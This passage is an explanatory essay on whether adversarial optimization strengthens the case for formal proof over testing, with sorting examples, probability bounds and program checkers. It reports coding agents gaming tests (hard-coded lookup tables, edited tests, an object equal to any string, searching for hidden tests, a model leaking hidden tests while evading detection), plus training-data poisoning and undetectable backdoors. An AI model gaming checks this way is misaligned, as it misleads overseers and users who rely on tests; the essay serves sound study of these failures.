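# Does adversarial optimization strengthen or weaken the case for proof over testing?

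## What do tests and proofs show, and what makes an error adversarial?

Testing and formal verification are two ways of checking that a program does what people want. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. Someone who verifies the program states in a formal language what it must do, then proves, in steps a machine can check, that it does so on every input. Testing takes little work and is nearly universal, while proof has taken a lot of work and been rare. AI systems now write a large share of new code and can write proofs as well, which reduces the work people must do to get a proof. They can also be very good at finding whatever gets their work past a check. People disagree about whether that skill makes proof more valuable relative to testing or undermines proof too.

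### A sorting routine, tested and proved

Take a routine that receives a list of whole numbers and should return them in ascending order. A programmer writes five test cases:

| Test | Input | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [ ] | [ ] |
| 2 | [4] | [4] |
| 3 | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| 4 | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| 5 | [5, 2, 5] | [2, 5, 5] |

A specification is a formal statement of what the routine must or must not do. For sorting, two clauses are enough:

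1. Order: each item in the output is less than or equal to the item after it.
2. Same items: every value occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

Here $f$ is the routine, and $S(x, y)$ means that the list $y$ meets both clauses for the input $x$. Passing the tests establishes $S(x, f(x))$ for five particular lists, while a proof establishes it for every list $x$. There are $2^{320}$ lists of exactly ten 32-bit numbers, roughly $2 \times 10^{96}$, which is too many to test. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that attaches machine-checked proofs to real software tasks, starts from the fact that testing a program on a finite set of inputs cannot certify its behaviour on the others.

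The five tests can miss an accidental error. Bubble sort runs through a list, swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats. Suppose the programmer's version mistakenly always stops after two passes. Two passes sort any list of up to three items, so the routine passes every test in the table. But given [4, 3, 2, 1], it returns [2, 1, 3, 4]. An attempt to prove the order clause would fail because the routine doesn't satisfy it.

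The tests support the claim of correctness on the inputs tested, while a proof supports correctness on all inputs, provided the specification, the world model and the proof checker are all right.

The specification may allow too much. Without the second clause, a routine that always returns an empty list is provably correct. The specification gap is the set of behaviours that a specification allows but its writers would reject. A specification may also cover less than a reader expects. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, a general-purpose AI, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original at every compression level. The theorem covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte.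 De Moura, who created Lean, regards this limit as an artifact of how the AI built the proof. The theorem also does not cover speed.

A proof relies on a world model, which is a formal description of the hardware, environment or people. For the sorting routine, the world model might assume little more than that the machine compares numbers correctly and that memory keeps what the program stores. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that programmers usually consider word length and memory capacity, assume that the machine executes their language correctly, and don't plan for hardware failure or overheating. The model gap is the set of situations in which the world model's predictions are wrong.

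The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects a proof, and its small core is called the kernel. De Moura says a kernel should be a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit completely. Nobody then has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the kernel checks every step. Slides from Lean (2026) list independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself. The rationale in the slides is that a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

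A proof's trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, the world model and the checker. Even a heavily verified system has a sizeable trusted base. Paulson asked a colleague how engineers test seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, and learned that they still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations outside the proof, timing, and how the kernel works with user-level libraries. They also test verified code to confirm that the interface is the one they intended, which amounts to testing the specification.

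### Guaranteed safe AI

A family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI applies the same structure to AI systems acting in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the certificate is a formal proof, a proof checker determines whether it is valid. Weaker certificates also qualify, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

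The sorting routine needs only a thin world model because its specification relates inputs to outputs. "This controller never lets the tank overheat" relates outputs to physical outcomes, so proving it requires a description of the tank. The description can be a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows at least everything the real system can do. A safety proof about such a model also holds for the real system, even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to establish safety for all of those behaviours.

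### Accidental and adversarial errors

The two-pass bubble sort contains an accidental error, one that arises without regard to how anyone will check the system. A routine that stores the five expected outputs in a table, looks up the input, and returns any other list unchanged also passes all five tests. Its error is adversarial, meaning that someone or something found it, or kept it, because it escapes the check.

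The two routines give the same results on the five tests, and the difference between them appears when the tester adds a sixth. Four different numbers in random order expose the two-pass slip one time in four, and ten different numbers expose it more than 99 times in 100. The programmer made the slip without thinking about the tests, so adding a test doesn't change it, whereas whoever built the lookup table can add a sixth row to pass the new test.

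An error is adversarial if it is selected for getting past the check. The selection can come from an attacker, from a generating system's own search, or from training, so it does not require malice.

The errors in a program may all be honest mistakes, but an attacker looks for inputs that trigger them. If a web service ran the two-pass sort, a hostile customer could repeatedly send four numbers in descending order, however rarely ordinary customers did. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They give the example of ChatGPT. Its developers evaluated it in detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

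The AI system that produces the code, plan or proof (the generating system) can search for outputs that pass. If it can see the tests or run them repeatedly, it can revise its program until it passes, for example by adding a special case for each test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, classes this misbehaviour as "visible-test overfitting"; the signs include code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings. De Moura reports that a C compiler built by a team of Anthropic's AI agents hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents developed software against visible tests of single features, and the software was then run on hidden tests that combined those features. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the hidden tests still revealed reward hacking. A human attacker can also act through the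 generating system, as in De Moura's example of someone who poisons an AI's training data so that the AI plants subtle bugs in whatever it writes.

Training can produce adversarial errors that nobody intended. Developers often train coding models by setting tasks and reinforcing the attempts that pass the tests. The lookup table earns the same reward as a real sorting function, so training strengthens whatever habits led to it. Optimization pressure is the strength of such training, or of a search carried out while the code is being written. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, uses the usual term for the result, reward hacking, which means that an agent obtains reward without accomplishing the intended task. Other researchers have observed it in frontier models. One of the benchmark's tasks involves an interpreter for the language Lua. An interpreter whose "assert" command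 never fails will still run every correct program to completion, so the benchmark includes programs that must stop with an error. Without them, an interpreter missing this feature would earn full marks, and a model could learn to leave the feature out without anything resembling a plan to deceive. Such habits may then appear in later work where the model never sees a test.

None of this makes adversarial error inevitable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logic problems, where they could have cheated by formalizing a problem incorrectly and proving the incorrect version. It found no systematic cheating when the same model wrote both the formal statement and the proof in one go. But this result covers only two models under modest pressure, and it is weak evidence of how models would behave after heavy training to produce proofs that pass the checker.

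### Where the dispute comes from

Doubts about program proofs are much older than AI-written code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read, rephrase, generalize and use its proof. They argued that nobody would do that for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also pointed out that requirements start out informal, so turning them into a specification must be an informal step too. A programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would therefore know that the program was formally correct, but not within what limits it works. They predicted that the message would never appear for real-life programs. It did appear for seL4, after a great deal of work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the proof as of 2009 at 20 person-years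 and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, objected that algorithms are logical structures open to deduction, but a program running on a machine is a physical process, which we can learn about only from experience. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, replied that all applied mathematics has this gap between a model and the thing modelled, and that the gap rules out absolute certainty but not well-justified belief. Barwise's view seems better, and it makes the quality of the world model an empirical question.

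De Millo and colleagues were thinking of human slips, and their 1979 paper mentions deliberate damage only in an aside about pranks and vandalism that nobody ever noticed. In 2025, Steve Omohundro connected the old dispute to AI. He blamed the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades and argued that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability, so a complex system without a safety proof is very likely unsafe. He and the physicist Max Tegmark had already made a broader case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which called proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In a comment on the forum post *provably safe ai*, Omohundro proposed treating such systems as full adversaries and added that even the most powerful of them "can't prove a falsehood".

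### The two arguments

Both sides can agree that optimization pressure makes tests less reliable, but they disagree about what it exploits once a proof covers the inputs that the tests left unchecked.

The coverage argument holds that adversarial optimization strengthens the case for proof. De Moura's short version is "A proof cannot be gamed." Spelled out, it has these premises:

1. Any fixed set of tests leaves inputs unchecked, and a capable optimizer can find or place errors there, so a passed test suite is weaker evidence the harder something has optimized for passing it.
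2. A proof leaves no input within the specification unchecked, and no amount of search produces a valid proof of a false statement.

It follows that the advantage of proof over testing grows with optimization pressure.

The displacement argument holds that the pressure moves and takes the advantage with it. Some of its supporters like formal methods. Zac Hatfield-Dodds does, and complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers on the subject substantially over-claim. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) disputes the common assumption that formal work is free of sloppiness. The premises are:

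1. A proof guarantees something about the real system only if the specification, the world model and the proof checker are right, and the proof covers none of them.
2. An optimizer strong enough to defeat good tests is strong enough to find faults in at least one of the three.
3. People who hold a proof look less hard for such faults. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect: designers who believe that a system cannot fail strip out its redundancies, and the eventual failure is massive.

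If all three premises hold, optimization pressure weakens the guarantee a proof offers in practice, and the case for preferring proof to testing gets weaker as generating systems become more capable.

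## Why does passing tests mean less under optimization?

How much optimization weakens the evidence from passing a test suite depends on how strong that evidence is without optimization, so it helps to start with a program that nobody has tuned to its tests.

### Random tests and accidental errors

Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs its users send, and a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the same source. All $n$ tests pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. To bound the failure rate, the tester looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

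$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

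The most demanding level in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 allows a failure probability of less than $10^{-8}$ per hour. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculates that reaching 95% confidence in that takes $3 \times 10^8$ hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for $t$ hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another $t$. Tests therefore can't establish extreme reliability even when every error is accidental, though they are good evidence for modest claims.

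Ladkin's conditions for the bound include perfect detection of failures, runs that don't depend on earlier runs, and future inputs that follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. An adversary breaks the last condition, and an unlucky customer can too. Ladkin describes critical software with a maintenance mode in which the critical function routinely fails. A particular combination of input values switches that mode on. The combination never appears in the supplier's operating records, but it occasionally appears in a new customer's otherwise matching inputs, so the customer's software occasionally fails. A malicious insider who knew the combination could make the software fail almost continually.

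*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on evaluating software by running it, argues that a slightly different mix of inputs can produce very different behaviour, because software is full of choice points where behaviour changes abruptly.

### A fault with a trigger

Suppose a function takes one 64-bit value and fails on exactly one of the $2^{64}$ possible values, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. A tester who tries a billion different values every second for a year would test $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ of them, or 0.17% of the total, and would have a 99.83% chance of missing the fault. Trying every value would take 585 years.

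The 3/n bound now puts the failure rate for random inputs below about $10^{-16}$. This is correct, since the real rate is about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, and if the inputs are random, nobody is likely to encounter the fault. But anyone who knows the value can make the function fail on the first attempt. The tester measured the average failure rate over random inputs, and an attacker has no reason to choose inputs at random.

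Someone can plant a trigger like this, but very rare faults also arise by accident. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Leaving such faults in place is reasonable only when they would be triggered by chance alone.

### Choosing among programs that pass

An attacker picks inputs for an existing program, whereas a generating system picks the program itself and can first check how its candidates perform on the tests.

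Retrying is enough to invalidate the 3/n bound. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests, so passing them all is decent evidence that a program fails less often than that. But if a generating system writes 100 such programs, tests each on 300 fresh inputs, and submits the first that passes, it will have one to submit 99.3% of the time. A tester who sees only the passing run would report the usual 95% confidence and would nearly always be misled.

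Things get worse if bad programs have an advantage in the search. Let $h$ be the share of bad programs among the candidates that pass. A single passing candidate is good with probability $1-h$, so $N$ independent ones are all good with probability $(1-h)^N$. If the system hands over a bad one whenever it has found one, then

$$P(\text{bad result}) = 1-(1-h)^N \approx 1-e^{-hN}$$

With $h$ at one in a million, the chance of a bad result grows like this:

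| Passing candidates searched ($N$) | Chance of a bad result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The approximation holds for small $h$ and depends only on the product $hN$. Making bad programs ten times rarer therefore lowers the risk as much as searching a tenth as far, and searching ten times as far cancels the improvement. The risk does not grow with $N$ only if $h$ is zero.

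The formula assumes that the system selects bad candidates over good ones. A system that picks at random from the programs that pass has a chance $h$ of picking a bad one, however many it looks at. If it selects good candidates over bad ones, it picks a bad one only when all $N$ are bad, which has probability $h^N$, so more search makes the result safer. The effect of more search therefore depends on what the system optimizes beyond passing the tests.

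A search can favor programs that exploit the tests without any motive to cheat. In one run of *SpecBench*, a coding agent had to build a C compiler, and a search program called AIDE kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests. One version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked them up. It passed none of the hidden tests but 97% of the visible ones, so AIDE chose it over the real compiler.

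Independence is a shakier assumption, because programs from the same model tend to have similar flaws. In the extreme case, where the candidates are either all good or all bad, searching more of them doesn't raise the risk above $h$. More generally, if $h is unknown but the same for the whole batch, using its average in the formula overstates the risk.

Candidates can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, with 20,111 agents in all. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Copying doesn't change the chance of a first cheat, but it multiplies cheats afterwards, so even a selector with no preference for them is likely to pick one.

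The formula also treats the search as blind, so it can badly understate the risk. Random search would practically never produce a lookup table that matches a given test suite, but an agent that can read the tests can write one on its first attempt. For such an agent, $N$ is a poor measure of how much optimization has taken place.

### Must a check be precise to withstand optimization?

In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that optimization does this in general, with or without an adversary. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of a million such draws almost always exceeds 4.

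Another of Garrabrant's examples shows how optimization can magnify a small mistake in the target. If you draw ten numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will usually be near 0 or near 1, with about equal chances. The same is true if you keep the one furthest from 0.501. With a very large number of draws, though, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, and the number furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly close to 0. An error of 0.002 in the target hardly matters under weak optimization, but under strong optimization it almost always determines which end of the range the result is near. A test suite is a target with errors of this sort, since it always differs somewhat from what people want.

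Garrabrant concludes that AI alignment needs mathematicians as well as scientists. Roughly, scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, while mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%, a distinction that starts to matter in practice under strong optimization. But Garrabrant does not demand proof. He calls certainty that an AI system is safe "an impossibly high standard" and asks for a deep formal understanding of the kind engineers have of steam engines.

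Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted the argument for a superintelligence vastly smarter than humans but doubted that it applied more widely. He argued that humans often optimize against one another and seem fairly good at keeping each other in check without a deep theory of how humans work. Perhaps, he suggested, people could keep this up as AI systems gradually become more powerful. Another commenter replied that securing software against human attackers already takes the same approach as securing it against a superintelligence, and that the two differ in how bad a failure would be. Shah thought this made sense but still expected that the AI systems people deploy won't look like a single agent optimizing for particular preferences.

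Shah's example is a fair objection to the idea that any optimization at all calls for mathematical precision, but the analogy with human society looks weak where the check is a test suite. Humans keep each other in check partly because their abilities are roughly equal, and partly because people caught trying to cheat usually face consequences. A coding agent can make thousands of attempts on a test suite, and it can normally fail without consequences.

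### How often do coding agents game their tests?

Software exploited weaknesses in its checks long before language models. In a 1998 experiment described in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), an evolutionary algorithm had to land simulated aircraft. It found a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and became zero, which earned a perfect score. Automated program repair systems search for a patch that makes a failing test suite pass. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the patches from three well-known systems amounted to deleting functionality.

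Cheating by modern agents is hard to measure because a program that passes may be honest work. Zhong and colleagues make honest success impossible by taking tasks from two coding benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written description. In some tasks they change one expected answer, and in others they add a test that conflicts with an existing one. The agents can read and edit the tests, but they are told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass means the agent cheated.

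Among tasks involving a real software repository, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted how often a test had called a function so it could return different answers to the same question. GPT-5 once built an object that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two tests that required different values.

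These rates come from tasks that agents could not pass honestly, so they overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) used unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's stored files, then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

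Gui's models cheated mostly on the hardest problems, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that had been easy in their original form. The two results may be compatible. An agent that can solve an easy problem honestly has little reason to cheat. But when no honest solution is possible, a problem that was originally easy probably leaves the agent more time to find a shortcut.

Models can game tests often enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate was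 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Vaid's experiments come closest to measuring $h$. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. If a third of passing candidates are bad, even a batch of ten independent ones contains at least one bad candidate 98% of the time.

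SpecBench's appendix has direct evidence on the effect of a longer search. It reports an earlier study in which three models had 100 steps to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast each piece ran on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole AI model trained with it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Not all of these cases are cheating, since a faster part doesn't always make the whole faster, but selection on a test score should produce this pattern.

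Tests also miss more of the intended behaviour in larger programs. In SpecBench tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. For example, a database might join tables and group rows but fail to do both in one query.

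The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models are worse. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from stronger models, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The benchmarks measure different things. A strong model is more likely to complete the task properly, which shrinks SpecBench's gap, and it is also better at cheating the tests when it can't.

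Figures from everyday use are far lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, the most frequent kind of misbehaviour occurred in about 0.25% of tasks. The misbehaviour in these tests included getting around restrictions and lying to users, so the figure isn't a rate of test gaming. It is still high for an agent in constant use, because the chance of at least one case in a thousand independent tasks is about 92%.

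### What reduces the gaming?

Instructions can greatly affect how often an agent cheats, and so can giving it an acceptable way to give up. The table compares cheating rates on impossible coding tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks).

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After | Source |
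|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | GPT-5, software repositories | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, software repositories | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, software repositories | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
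| Instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Instruction not to hack | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | *Reward Hacking* |

The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from using the other tricks. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but somewhat reduced honest performance. Allowing fewer attempts helps a little. Averaged over the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the cheating rate on conflicting tests from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

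More thorough visible tests had mixed effects in SpecBench. When the visible suite included tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. Asking agents to review their own work for signs of gaming was no more reliable. Reviews after each apparent improvement cut the rate of gaming from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

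Catching a cheat may not stop the next one. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

Newer models seem to behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has completed a task. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. However, METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, and said that if future models showed much less of this behavior, it might worry that they had learned to evade detection. The Anthropic card gives some support for that worry, since it lists Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without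 detection.

Even if the declines are entirely real, they lower $h$ but not to zero. GPT-5's fell from 54% to 9%, a sixfold drop. If the share of bad programs among those that pass started small and also fell sixfold, a generating system that searched six times as many candidates would return the risk to its earlier level.

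## Can adversarial testing restore the evidence?

The generating systems described so far could often read the tests or try again after failing them, which made the tests easier to pass. A tester can remove both advantages and also use optimization to search for failures.

### Hidden and fresh tests

Hiding the tests prevents the lookup table in the sorting example from working, because its builder no longer knows which five lists to store. But a hidden test suite provides weaker evidence the more it is used. Suppose it has 100 yes-or-no questions and the tester reports the total score after each submission. The generating system can change one answer at a time and keep each change that raises the score. After about 100 submissions, it will have a perfect score even if it can't solve any of the questions.

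Fresh tests, which the tester draws only after the generating system has handed over its output, don't have this weakness. The earlier formula for passing every test, $(1-p)^n$, therefore applies however the program came about. If the system submits $N$ programs and each one faces its own $n$ fresh tests, the chance that any program with a failure rate of $p$ or more gets through is at most $N(1-p)^n$. To keep that chance below 5%, the tester needs

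$$n \approx \frac{\ln(20N)}{p}$$

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 3,000 tests per program for a single submission, 7,600 for 100 submissions and 16,800 for a million. The tester can offset a millionfold increase in search with less than six times as many tests on each program. The selection formula gave a pessimistic result because it assumed a fixed share of bad programs among those that pass, but every extra fresh test shrinks that share.

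The function that fails on a single 64-bit value will still pass adversarial testing. The tester also needs a way to tell whether the output for a new input is correct, which is easy for sorting but hard for most of what people want from an AI system.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for rare failures. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this for trained agents. One is to search directly for situations that minimize the agent's expected reward. The other is to train a second model to predict which situations will cause failure, and concentrate testing on those. Failures that random testing would have taken days to find turned up in minutes. Some agents that matched humans on average at finding a goal in a maze failed completely on surprisingly simple mazes.

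The usual tool for ordinary software is a fuzzer, which generates huge numbers of inputs, often by making small changes to earlier ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the program each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach a new branch. If the function that fails on one 64-bit value compares its input with the trigger one byte at a time, and takes a new branch after each match, the fuzzer can find the eight bytes one after another in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts. Blind guessing could take $2^{64}$. But whoever planted the trigger can make the program compare a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored hash instead. Getting some of the bytes right then gives the fuzzer no useful feedback, so it has to guess blindly.

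Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that a tester who finds $n$ inputs that cause failure knows that at least $n$ exist, whereas security requires knowing that at most $n$ exist. A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would have found whatever an adversary could find. When the errors are accidental and the adversary is an outside attacker, the tester may well find what the attacker could, since the tester can read the source code and search first. A generating system that plants an error has a larger advantage than an outside attacker because it doesn't have to search for the error.

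### Checking each result

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Manuel Blum proposed checking a program's results as it produces them. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give Blum's definition. A program checker for a problem is an algorithm that receives an input $I$, a confidence level $k$ and a program $P$, which it can run on inputs of its choice. For all programs $P$ that always halt, and for every $I$ and $k$, it must meet two conditions:

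- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.
- If $P$ gives a wrong answer for $I$, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least $1-2^{-k}$.

This is useful against an optimizer because it holds for all programs. The probability comes entirely from the checker's random choices, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program or how many alternatives they tried first.

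Matrix multiplication has an especially simple check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications. Faster methods exist, but UC Davis' *Lecture 10* notes that their code may get complicated and therefore buggy. To check a claimed product $C$ of $A$ and $B$, the tester picks a vector $r$ whose entries are randomly 0 or 1, and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes roughly $3n^2$ steps. For example, let

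$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The true product has an 8 where $C$ has a 9. There are four possible vectors:

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Yes |

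A random draw exposes this error half the time, and it exposes any other wrong matrix, whatever its size, at least as often. Let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some entry $d \neq 0$, in row $i$ and column $j$. With every other entry of $r$ fixed, switching the $j$-th from 0 to 1 changes the $i$-th entry of $Dr$ by $d$, so that entry of $Dr$ can't be zero both times. At least half of all possible vectors therefore expose the error, and $k$ independent draws all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$.

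For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 40 draws take about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ steps, compared with $10^{12}$ multiplications for the schoolbook method. A wrong answer passes all 40 less than once in a trillion times. Submitting a million wrong matrices raises a system's chances at most a millionfold, which 20 more draws offset. The tester only has to keep $r$ unpredictable. A system that could predict $r$ would choose a wrong matrix whose errors cancel for that vector, as they do for (1, 0) in the table.

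Kompella and Adleman built a checker for modular exponentiation, the calculation behind RSA encryption. Given a program's answer for $a^b$, the checker picks a random $f$, asks the program for $a^f$ and $a^{b+f}$, and tests whether the answers for $a^b$ and $a^f$ multiply to the answer for $a^{b+f}$. Before that, it uses similar identities to establish that the program is right for most exponents. They point out that such a check covers the hardware and operating system as well as the software, whereas a proof about the program would have to assume that the hardware and operating system work.

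A program can also supply evidence along with its answer. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* adds to bubble sort a record of where each output item came from. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 2, 3] comes with the record (2, 3, 1), because its items stood second, third and first in the input. A validator checks that the output is in order, that each item matches its recorded position and that no position occurs twice. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the list, and it is simple enough that its designers proved it correct. It would reject any unsorted list produced by the two-pass sort or the lookup table. Deavours describes a sorting checker that uses random hash functions.

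### Why few tasks have such checks

Any problem a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which solves it again with a correct program and compares the answers. A useful checker must be much faster, and its speed depends on special structure in the problem, such as an identity that links the answer on one input to the answers on other, random inputs. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that even Blum and Kannan's classic approach can take longer than the computation it checks, because it may rerun the program on modified inputs.

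In theory, fast checking is possible far more widely. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how a verifier can question two provers and check their answers against each other. The verifier can then confirm the outcome of any computation of $T$ steps in time that grows only as a power of $\log T$, plus a little more than the time needed to read the input. But *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, explains that such methods take the computation as given. They establish that someone ran a particular program correctly, but not whether it was the right program to run.

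A request to write a C compiler or plan an evacuation doesn't come with a program that defines the right answer. Checkers and proofs both need such a specification, so the specification gap is the same for both. Researchers have trained "self-proving" models that must convince a verifier of each answer, but *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that people have to design those verifiers by hand. The mathematical guarantees are also weaker when the verifier is a person. Classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly, but people reviewing a model's answers make mistakes, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to do without that assumption.

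### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

Without a fast check, the tester has to search, and cryptography can make the search infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it has held back. The company wants a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

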